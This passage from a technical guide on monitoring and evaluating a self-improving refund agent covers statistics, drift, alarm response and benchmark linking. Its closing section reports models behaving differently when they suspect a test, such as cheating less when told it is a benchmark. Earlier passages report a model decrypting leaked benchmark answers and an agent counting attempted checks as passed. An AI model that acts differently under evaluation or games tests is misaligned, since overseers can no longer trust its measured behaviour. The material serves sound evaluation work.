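(The plain ratio for L-112 is 3.6 here because the comparison includes the sessions that used the lesson.) L-112 now correctly ranks as the more suspicious of the two. The drawback is that a new and truly dangerous lesson also looks mild until it has failed several times.

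Shrinkage improves the ranking, but the shop still has to decide how far down the list to investigate. Insisting on no false signals at all would hide most of the real ones. The usual compromise is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the shop calculates a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of an excess at least this large if the lesson had no effect. It sorts the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last pair for which

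p-value ≤ (position in the list / number of pairs) × allowed rate

It then flags that pair and all those above it. With 6,000 pairs and an allowed rate of 10%, the limit is 0.000017 for the first pair and 0.00013 for the eighth. Lesson L-112 has a p-value of about 0.00012. If that is the smallest p-value and no other pair stands out, the procedure won't flag L-112, despite its ratio of 4. If L-112 ranks eighth, the procedure will flag it and the seven pairs above it, since so many small p-values are unlikely to be chance. An operator could still investigate L-112 in the first case, because double refunds cost money and a replay is cheap, but the evidence is weaker than the interval from 2.2 to 7.3 suggests.

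Heller and Gur (2011) explain in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* that the procedure can be too strict when counts are small. The lesson with one double refund in ten sessions has a p-value of about 0.08, so it could never pass, yet it still counts among the 6,000 and makes the limit stricter for the others. Heller and Gur's alternative procedures allow for this. *DiscreteFDR* (2019), a software package for methods of this kind, includes a real example in which researchers tested 2,446 drugs for an excess of amnesia reports.

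English hospital regulators have monitored at a larger scale. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2011) describe a system that could run around 200,000 CUSUMs at once, for about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital trusts. They found that keeping false signals below 10% usually led to a p-value limit near 0.001. They fixed the limit there because one that moves with the data is hard to explain. The same limit would give the refund shop about six false signals among 6,000 harmless pairs.

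### Looking at the results every day

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. Suppose the shop runs a trial of the agent with and without lessons, checks the difference every morning for four weeks, and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5% level. If the lessons make no difference, each check has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of at least one in 28 checks is about 27%, and with enough checks it becomes almost certain.

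A *confidence sequence* solves this with a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however many times anyone looks. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula. For a success rate measured over t independent requests, it becomes

average ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4 / 0.05)) / t)

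After 5,600 requests, the margin is 2.8 points, compared with 1.2 for an ordinary interval at a success rate near 70%. Howard and colleagues' more refined versions are less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval. With the wider interval, the manager can check the results every morning and stop the trial at any time for any reason.

Confidence sequences are good for trials and for checking a new snapshot from its first day. They are slower to detect that a long-running agent has got worse, because the average includes all the earlier results. If the reopening rate goes from 10% to 15% after four good weeks, the running average takes another week to reach 11%, while the CUSUM would usually signal on the second day. Restarting the sequence with every release helps, but restarting it every night brings back the problem of repeated tests.

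A shortage of human checks often limits how quickly a regression can be detected. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a second language model to help estimate the error rate of a question-answering model when few answers have human labels. In one experiment, the question-answering model's true error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The alarm came about 220 steps later, at around step 500, compared with step 530 without the second model. False alarms stayed below the 15% target.

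Most monitors of this kind also assume that the system stays the same. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a test for a service that its operators both check repeatedly and change, which is closer to the refund agent with its nightly updates. The test checks whether every version has kept its error rate within an agreed allowance, and the operator has to finalize each version before the next question arrives. The search through 6,000 pairs needs corrections for both repeated looks and multiple tests. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024) combines the two for drug-safety databases. A small shop might do better to run the search once a month and use each month's sessions only once.

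### Slow drift and rare disasters

A monitor that always compares this week with the previous four can miss a slow decline, as a weekly replay test can. If the reopening rate rises by half a point a month, it will go from 10% to 16% in a year without any one week looking unusual. Steiner and colleagues make this objection to surgical charts that keep updating the expected rate. Agents that write lessons could plausibly decline this way too. *Hippo* (2026), which presents a memory method, reports that agents that keep accumulating experience without consolidating it can lose their early gains and end up worse than with no memory.

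A fixed baseline avoids that problem but causes false alarms when the agent changes for good reasons. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found this trade-off in simulated groups of agents and suspect that every monitor faces it.

Even with a fixed baseline, a small decline can be easy to dismiss. If the reopening rate settles at 11%, the chart with a threshold of 4 will signal about every ten days instead of every 27. Each alarm will look false when someone investigates it, and the shop may be tempted to raise the threshold. A rising number of unexplained alarms is a reason to test the current snapshot against an old one.

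Improvement can also hide a regression. If good lessons bring the reopening rate down to 7% and a bad one pushes it back to 10%, the chart shows no problem. Steiner and colleagues run a second chart to detect improvement, and they re-estimate the expected rate when that chart signals. The refund shop could likewise lower its baseline when the agent improves, but it should raise the baseline only after someone has found a cause outside the agent, such as a new returns policy.

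Some drift never affects the reopening rate, like the agent's habit of offering store credit first. The shop has to chart the behaviour itself. A common tool is the population stability index, which divides a quantity into ranges and adds up, over all of them,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Many companies raise an alarm when the index reaches 0.2. But with ten ranges and only 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 / 50, or 0.18. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports a simulation of 30 days in which nothing changed. The index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. The refund agent gets 200 requests a day across all types, so checking each type daily would be useless. A CUSUM on the share of cases in which the agent offers credit first would work better.

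Statistical charts are too slow to catch an increase in rare, serious failures. Suppose the agent normally pays the wrong person once in 10,000 requests, and a new lesson makes this four times as likely. A CUSUM designed for that change, with a threshold of 4, would take about 14,000 requests, or ten weeks, to signal. By then the agent would have paid the wrong person five or six times. Allévius and Höhle point out that health agencies treat a single case of Ebola as a serious threat but respond to *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, only when cases cluster. The shop likewise needs a short list of failures that it investigates every time they happen.

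### Responding to an alarm

**The shop should verify the data**, because a signal may come from a new grader, a duplicated log or a courier's bad week. Of 85 alerts about English hospitals between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator pursued 42 with the hospital after checking the data. But such explanations can also become excuses. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust, had set off alarms since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found that too many patients had been dying there for some time. The shop should set a time limit for this step, say one day, and treat the alarm as real if nobody has explained it by then.

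The shop can contain the harm before it knows the cause. If double refunds have risen, it can require a clerk's approval for any second payment on an order, hide lesson L-112 from the agent, and pause the nightly updates, since tonight's revision might copy the bad advice into other lessons. If the agent appears to have paid the wrong person, the shop should contain the harm before verifying the problem.

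The shop should replay the failures without the suspect lesson, because reading the records is a poor way to find the cause. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites results in which methods for tracing failures in groups of agents identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. To test L-112, the shop restores the snapshot that handled the 12 failed cases and runs each case in its test environment, five times with the lesson and five times without it. If the agent pays twice in, say, 34 of the 60 runs with the lesson and 3 of the 60 without it, the lesson is almost certainly the cause. If it pays twice about equally often in both, the shop should try an older snapshot next. If that fails too, the cause may be the base model or a tool.

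The shop should also replay some cases where the lesson worked. If L-112 tells the agent to retry a failed payment, removing it may stop the double refunds but leave other customers unpaid.

When many abilities have got worse or the cause is unclear, restoring the last good snapshot is quicker and safer than repairing individual lessons, but it also removes every useful lesson added since then. If the replay points to one lesson, the shop can reword it, for example to make the agent check the payment record before it retries, and send the new wording through the usual gate.

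As with an outdated rule, deleting the bad lesson may not remove everything the agent derived from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more thorough repair on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which an agent had already acted on a faulty memory. The method uses a log that links every memory to the claims, actions and later memories that depended on it. It follows these links from the faulty memory, keeps any conclusion with independent support, sets aside derived memories that repeat the faulty information, and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer.

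This repair method produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model decided what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back 26.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the alternative, which redid more of the work. A correct answer straight after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone. The method also needs someone to identify the faulty memory first. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends judging a rollback by how many of the affected items it repaired, not just by whether it repaired the item someone first reported.

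Few agents have such tools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for reversing effects outside the agent, such as payments, were rarer still. Restoring a snapshot won't bring back money the refund agent has paid out. But the retrieval log lists the 400 sessions that used L-112, so clerks can check each one against the payment records and contact the affected customers.

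Before the nightly updates start again, the shop should mark those 400 case records as affected by a bad lesson. Otherwise the agent may read them as examples of good work and write the same lesson again. The shop should also add the 12 failures to the replay set, with new names and amounts, and reset the CUSUM to zero. The clerks should keep approving second payments until the CUSUM has stayed low for a few weeks.

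## Comparing scores when the agent, the model and the tasks all change

Live monitoring compares the refund agent's current performance with its recent performance. The shop will eventually want to compare the agent with the version from a year earlier, but the lessons, base model, returns policy and customers' requests will probably all have changed in that time.

The test also becomes less useful over time if the shop keeps it unchanged. The agent comes to solve nearly every task, some of the test's answers no longer follow the shop's rules, and parts of the test may have leaked into the lesson store. But if the shop writes a new test, nobody can tell whether 70% on it is better or worse than last year's 74%, because the new tasks may be harder.

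A test's target score range can become outdated within weeks. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, aimed for scores between 46.9% and 74.6% from the models available on 24 August 2026. By 14 October its public board listed 108 models, of which only 29 scored in that range. Another 22 scored above it. Scores ran from 0% to 91.6%, so the test could still rank models, but the target range no longer held. A score therefore needs a date and a record of how other agents did on the same tasks at the time.

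### A test in three parts

The final set of tasks, which the shop uses four times a year, can combine old and new material (the shop's figures are still invented):

| Part | Tasks | When it changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 60 | Only when a rule changes or the core leaks | Connects this year's scores with last year's |
| Rotating tasks | 140 | Every quarter, from recent requests | Keeps the test close to current work |
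| Sealed reserve | Four packs of 60 | The shop opens one pack a year | Shows whether the core has leaked |

The clerks prepare 300 tasks at once and divide them at random into five packs. One pack becomes the core and the others go into the reserve. Because the split is random, an agent that has seen none of the tasks should do about equally well on the core and on a newly opened pack. A much higher score on the core suggests a leak. With 60 tasks per pack, the gap has to reach about 15 points to stand out from noise, so this check catches only large leaks.

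The opened pack can then replace the core. Because the agent took both in the same week, the shop knows their relative difficulty and can still compare new scores with old ones. Even a core that never leaks needs replacing eventually, because the shop's decisions come to suit any test set it uses repeatedly.

### Searching the lesson store for leaked tasks

Test tasks can leak by accident. If records of test runs are saved in the same folder as live cases, the nightly revision will write lessons from the test runs too. Researchers try to prevent this by restricting access. *EvoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, gives a learning method the training tasks and their results, but reveals each test prompt only during the test and never reveals the answers. In *SkillEvolver* (2026), where an agent writes and refines skills, software blocks every tool call that reaches outside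 one folder created for that run.

An agent with web access may find a test's answers online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, have leaked onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A shop's private test is safer as long as nobody publishes it.

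Since blocking can fail, the shop should also search the lesson store before each quarterly test:

1. Search for the order numbers, names and unusual amounts in the test tasks. Search too for a *canary string*, a random code that the operator puts in every test file and nowhere else.
2. Run each task's first message through the agent's own search and read the lessons that come up. This finds paraphrases that a text search would miss.
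3. Have a person judge whether each suspicious lesson is general advice or an answer.
4. Change the amounts in the affected tasks and run them again. An agent that relies on a stored answer will tend to pay the old amount.

*SkillRevise* (2026), which improves skills written by language models, has a useful standard for the third step. A stored skill may contain reusable guidance, but not the answers to particular tasks, hidden facts about the grader or shortcuts that would work only once. By this standard, the refund agent may keep "share a bundle discount in proportion to price" even if a test task needs that rule, but not "refund 32 for the kettle in order R-20614" or a note that the grader checks only the first payment.

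An agent's behaviour can also reveal a leak. In *CyberEvolver* (2026), agents attack practice computer systems and submit a secret string, called a flag, to prove they succeeded. The audit checked for agents that submitted a flag before properly examining the target or without seeing any evidence for it. Successful agents generally worked through many steps first, so they probably weren't just recalling answers, though this doesn't rule out that the base model had read about the same weaknesses in training. The refund agent would show the same sign of a leak if it paid the correct amount on a bundle return without opening the invoice.

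### Linking two tests through a reference agent

A *reference agent* is a frozen agent that the operator reruns on each new test to detect changes in difficulty. The shop's reference agent has no lessons and uses a fixed version of a base model. Each task includes the shop's current policy, so the reference agent doesn't fail just because a rule has changed.

Suppose the results are these:

| | Last spring's test | Today's test |
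|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 70% | 62% |
| The shop's agent at the time | 74% | 70% |
| Lead over the reference | 4 points | 8 points |

The agent's raw score fell by 4 points. But the reference, which hasn't changed, scored 8 points lower, so the new test is probably harder. The agent's lead over the reference doubled from 4 points to 8.

Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison because they mean different things at different levels. If the reference scores 96%, no agent can lead it by 8 points. Statisticians often use *log-odds* instead, the logarithm of the odds of success:

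log-odds = ln(success rate / failure rate)

Last spring's agent had log-odds of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, and the reference had 0.85, so the lead was 0.20. Today the agent has 0.85 and the reference has 0.49, so the lead has grown on this scale too, to 0.36. Adding today's lead to the reference's old log-odds gives 0.85 + 0.36 = 1.21, which converts back to 77%. Today's agent would therefore have scored roughly 77% on last spring's test, compared with the 74% that last spring's agent scored.

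The agent's lead can grow on one scale and shrink on the other. If last spring's scores had been 90% for the reference and 94% for the agent, the lead would have grown from 4 points to 8 but shrunk from 0.55 to 0.36 in log-odds. The agent would have gone from avoiding two fifths of the reference's failures to avoiding only about a fifth. The shop should choose its scale before seeing the results, and log-odds are usually the better choice when the tests differ much in difficulty.

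Noise matters more here than in a single test because the comparison uses four scores. If each lead has a standard error of 3.4 points, as in the earlier paired test on 200 tasks, the 4-point growth has a margin of error of about 9 points. Each test would need about 1,100 tasks to reduce that margin to 4 points. If last spring's snapshot still runs, the shop should test it on today's tasks as well. Comparing the two agents on the same tasks cuts the margin to about 7 points, though the old snapshot may score lower on tasks whose rules have changed.

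It is also worth splitting the lead by parts of the test:

| | Core tasks | New tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 42 of 60 (70%) | 82 of 140 (59%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Today's agent | 51 of 60 (85%) | 89 of 140 (64%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Lead in log-odds | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

On the new tasks, today's agent is barely further ahead than last spring's agent was. Most of its apparent progress comes from the core tasks, which may have leaked. The gap might also arise because the lessons suit the kinds of request that were common when the clerks wrote the core, or by chance, since there are only 60 tasks. The shop could check for a leak by opening a reserve pack early. If the agent does as well there as on the core, a leak is unlikely.

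### Item response theory

The calculation above treats all the tasks in a test as equally hard. *Item response theory*, which examiners use to compare people who took different versions of an exam, gives each task its own difficulty. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance p that an agent solves a task follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

An agent solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is 1 higher, and 88% of the time when it is 2 higher.

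Ignoring differences in task difficulty can make a gap between agents look too small. Suppose half the tasks have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. An agent with ability 0 will score 50%, and one with ability 1 will score 61%. The log-odds of their total scores differ by only 0.45, although their abilities differ by 1.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program finds the values that best fit a table of which agents solved which tasks. The table needs results from more than one agent, because a failure may mean a hard task or a weak agent. The tests must also share tasks or agents. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that examiners usually link two tests through questions that appear in both or people who take both. It links different parts of a benchmark by using the same language models on each, because every model can answer every question.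 The refund shop has both kinds of link, since the core tasks appear in every test and the reference agent takes every test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. It places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, an average of about seven per model. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty wouldn't change the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero. The paper sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. The shop could set its reference agent's ability to zero, and every other agent's ability would then be its lead over the reference.

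A more flexible version, the two-parameter model, also estimates how sharply each task separates strong agents from weak ones. Results from only five or six agents are too few to estimate this reliably, so the Rasch model is a better choice in that case. Both models assume that an agent with higher ability has a better chance of success on every task, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out.

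### When linking fails

Real agents have different strengths, which breaks that assumption. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. If the shop's agent runs on one family of models and the reference agent on another, a new test with more photographs of damaged goods could change the lead even though neither agent has changed.

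A reference from a different supplier can reveal this. Suppose the shop had one that scored 71% last spring and 67% today. Its log-odds fell by 0.19, compared with 0.36 for the original reference. The agent's log-odds fell by 0.20, so it hasn't improved relative to this reference. The shop should report both results and find out which tasks cause the disagreement.

Examiners say a task shows *differential item functioning* when it is unusually hard or easy for one group, after allowing for ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for such questions in translated benchmarks. It uses the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages as anchors to align the two scales. It then tests whether each remaining question is harder or easier than in English by more than chance would explain, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to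 limit false discoveries. The shop could do the same with two families of base model instead of two languages, if it has several agents from each. It can then leave out tasks that favour one family, such as those with photographs, when it links the tests. It should keep those tasks in the ordinary score because customers do send photographs.

Linking also gets weaker as the agent moves away from the reference. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds its anchor set from tasks that at least one model in a reference panel solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is much stronger than the whole panel, too few tasks are near its level to measure it well. The method then generates harder tasks and places them on the same scale. For the refund shop, a reference that scores 95% or 10% gives little information about how hard the test is, so the shop needs to replace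 it before its score gets that high or low.

Suppliers also withdraw old models. If the shop has notice, it can run the old reference and its replacement on the same test. If they score 62% and 68%, the replacement is ahead by 0.26 in log-odds, and the shop adds 0.26 to every later lead over the replacement. Each handover adds an error of roughly 0.15 with 200 tasks, nearly as large as the improvement in the worked example. Three handovers would add a combined error of about 0.26. At least one reference should therefore run on a model whose weights the operator can download and keep. If a model disappears without an overlap, the shop can connect the old scores with the new ones only through the core tasks and their stored results.

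### Upgrading the base model

An upgrade changes the agent and may change what its lessons are worth. Testing the old and new models, each with and without the old lessons, separates the two:

| | Without lessons | With the old lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 70% | 78% |
| New base model | 79% | 80% |

Without lessons, the new model scores nine points higher than the old one. But lessons add only one point to the new model's score, compared with eight for the old model. The shop's customers would therefore see a rise from 78% to 80%, which makes the upgrade look minor. All four copies (each model with and without lessons) should take the same tasks in the same week. With 200 tasks, a one-point gain has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the shop needs more tasks or repeated runs before it discards anything.

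Old lessons can also do harm. Zheng and colleagues evolved the self-rewriting agent in SEAGym on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then ran it on two other models. The table shows how many of 55 held-out tasks each model solved.

| Base model | Original version | Version evolved on DeepSeek | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 (40.0%) | 27 (49.1%) | +9.1 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 25 (45.5%) | 29 (52.7%) | +7.3 points |
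| GPT-5.4 | 26 (47.3%) | 24 (43.6%) | −3.6 points |

Switching the original version of the agent from DeepSeek to GPT-5.4 raised its success rate from 40.0% to 47.3%. An operator who made the same switch but kept everything the agent had learned would have seen the rate fall from 49.1% to 43.6%, and might have blamed the new model.

GLM gained only four tasks and GPT-5.4 lost only two, and each agent attempted each task once. But GPT-5.4 also did worse on 80 questions from other subjects, answering 24 correctly instead of 31. Zheng and colleagues also let agents evolve on GLM and GPT-5.4, then tested every combination of evolved agent and model. On the 55 tasks, the evolved versions gained an average of 6.1 points on the model they had evolved on and 0.3 points on the other two. Part of that advantage may come from selection, because the researchers chose each snapshot by its validation score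 on the model it had evolved on. The agents also changed tools and software, which may transfer between models less well than written lessons.

The records of the changes suggest that the gains didn't carry over because each agent had repaired the failures it saw with its own model. On GLM, the agent once spent 28 messages researching a protein task and never wrote the required file, so the updates added reminders to produce output. On GPT-5.4, a typical failure was to count an attempted check as a passed one, so the updates tracked whether checks had passed. A model that doesn't make a given mistake doesn't benefit from the repair but still has to work around it.

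A better model sometimes gains more. Lin and colleagues took trading skills written with Qwen3.8-Max and gave them to three smaller models. SkillBoost's skills raised the score by 0.27 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.03 for the 9-billion one and 1.96 for the 27-billion one. The largest model may have been better at applying complicated advice, but it also belongs to the same generation as the model that wrote the skills, so size may not be the reason.

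### Retesting and retiring old lessons

A lesson can stop helping because the new model would do the same thing without it. This could explain why Ye and colleagues' stronger agent had little to gain from memory on web tasks. For the refund agent, the lesson "check how many items share a discount" might prevent a mistake that only the old model made. A lesson can also limit a better model. If the old model misread photographs, a lesson to send every damaged item to a clerk was sensible, but it would stop the new model from settling cases it could handle.

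Lessons about the shop, such as how it shares bundle discounts, should last longer. Before an upgrade, the operator can sort the stored lessons into facts about the shop and advice about how to work, then test the new model with both groups, with each alone and with neither. A set of lessons that the new model writes from the original case records is also worth testing, since its mistakes will differ from the old model's.

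The shop should retest its lessons before every planned change of base model, after any sign that a supplier has changed the model, and perhaps once a year otherwise. It might retire a group of lessons if the upper end of the group's estimated gain is below two points on the requests those lessons match. But a lesson meant to prevent rare, serious errors, such as refunding a fraudster, may be worth keeping even if it never changes the success rate. The shop should retire such a lesson only if the new model passes the relevant fraud cases without it over many runs. The shop should store retired lessons because it may have to go back to the old model.

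### Agents that recognise tests

A test score is a poor guide to live work if the agent behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the main difference is that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity.

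*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model rated each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The figures come from behavioural audits, so they don't show how often the model would suspect a test in an ordinary refund request.

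A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of the possible effect. It put models, including Fable 5.2, in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took a shortcut without the line | Took a shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
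| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An operator who upgraded from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 would measure a fall of 23 points with one version of the test and 46 with the other. These results come from one environment, and the post calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, so it doesn't behave well in every test.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which removing passages about being tested from a model's reasoning increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting such passages reduced it. OpenAI likewise writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

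Reference agents can't correct for changes in behaviour caused by noticing a test. An older reference may not notice the test, so a newer agent that does will gain a lead on safe behaviour that it may not keep with customers. The effect is probably smaller for skills such as calculating a refund, because noticing a test doesn't give an agent the ability to calculate correctly. Lessons could make the problem worse by helping the agent recognise later tests. For example, it may record that test orders always come from the same five customers, so the search for leaked content should also cover descriptions of the test.

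Tests drawn from real traffic are harder for the agent to recognise as tests. The shop can rebuild recent requests, keeping their spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and earlier messages but replacing names and addresses with realistic fake ones. The agent may still recognise a test if the copy of the payment system responds differently from the real one, or if a simulated customer answers too quickly or too politely.

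The shop can check how much test and live behaviour still differ by replaying live cases with the snapshot that first handled them. Suppose the agent skipped a required identity check in 60 of 1,000 live requests but in only 20 of the same 1,000 when replayed. The test would then make the agent look more careful than it is. The agent may have recognised the test, or the copy may have some other flaw, but in either case the shop should rely on live records for that behaviour. The shop can also tell the agent in half of its test runs that it is being tested. If the agent behaves differently in those runs, its test results depend on whether it believes it is being tested.

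### A changed agent or a changed standard

Scores can also move because the shop now expects something different. Suppose that in June the shop decides that a good reply must explain how the agent calculated the refund. The March score was 74% and the September score is 72%, so the agent seems slightly worse. The shop has kept the full replies and payment records from both months, so the clerks can mark both sets of work by both standards:

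| | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| March's work | 74% | 66% |
| September's work | 73% | 72% |

Between March and September, the agent hardly changed by the old standard but improved by six points by the new one. The chart showed a fall of two points because it scored March's work under the old standard and September's under the new, higher one, which alone lowers March's score by eight points.

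Re-marking old work to a new standard is fair only if the agent could have met that standard with the instructions it had. March's agent should not lose marks for following a returns period that the shop has since shortened. The shop should give March's snapshot the new policy, remove any lessons that state the old period, and run it on the new tasks. If 12 of the 60 core tasks depend on the returns period, the shop can still use the other 48 to link the two years' scores.

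If the old cases in the grader audit show that the clerks have become stricter without a decision to change the standard, the clerks can regrade a sample of last year's work before anyone concludes that the agent has got worse.
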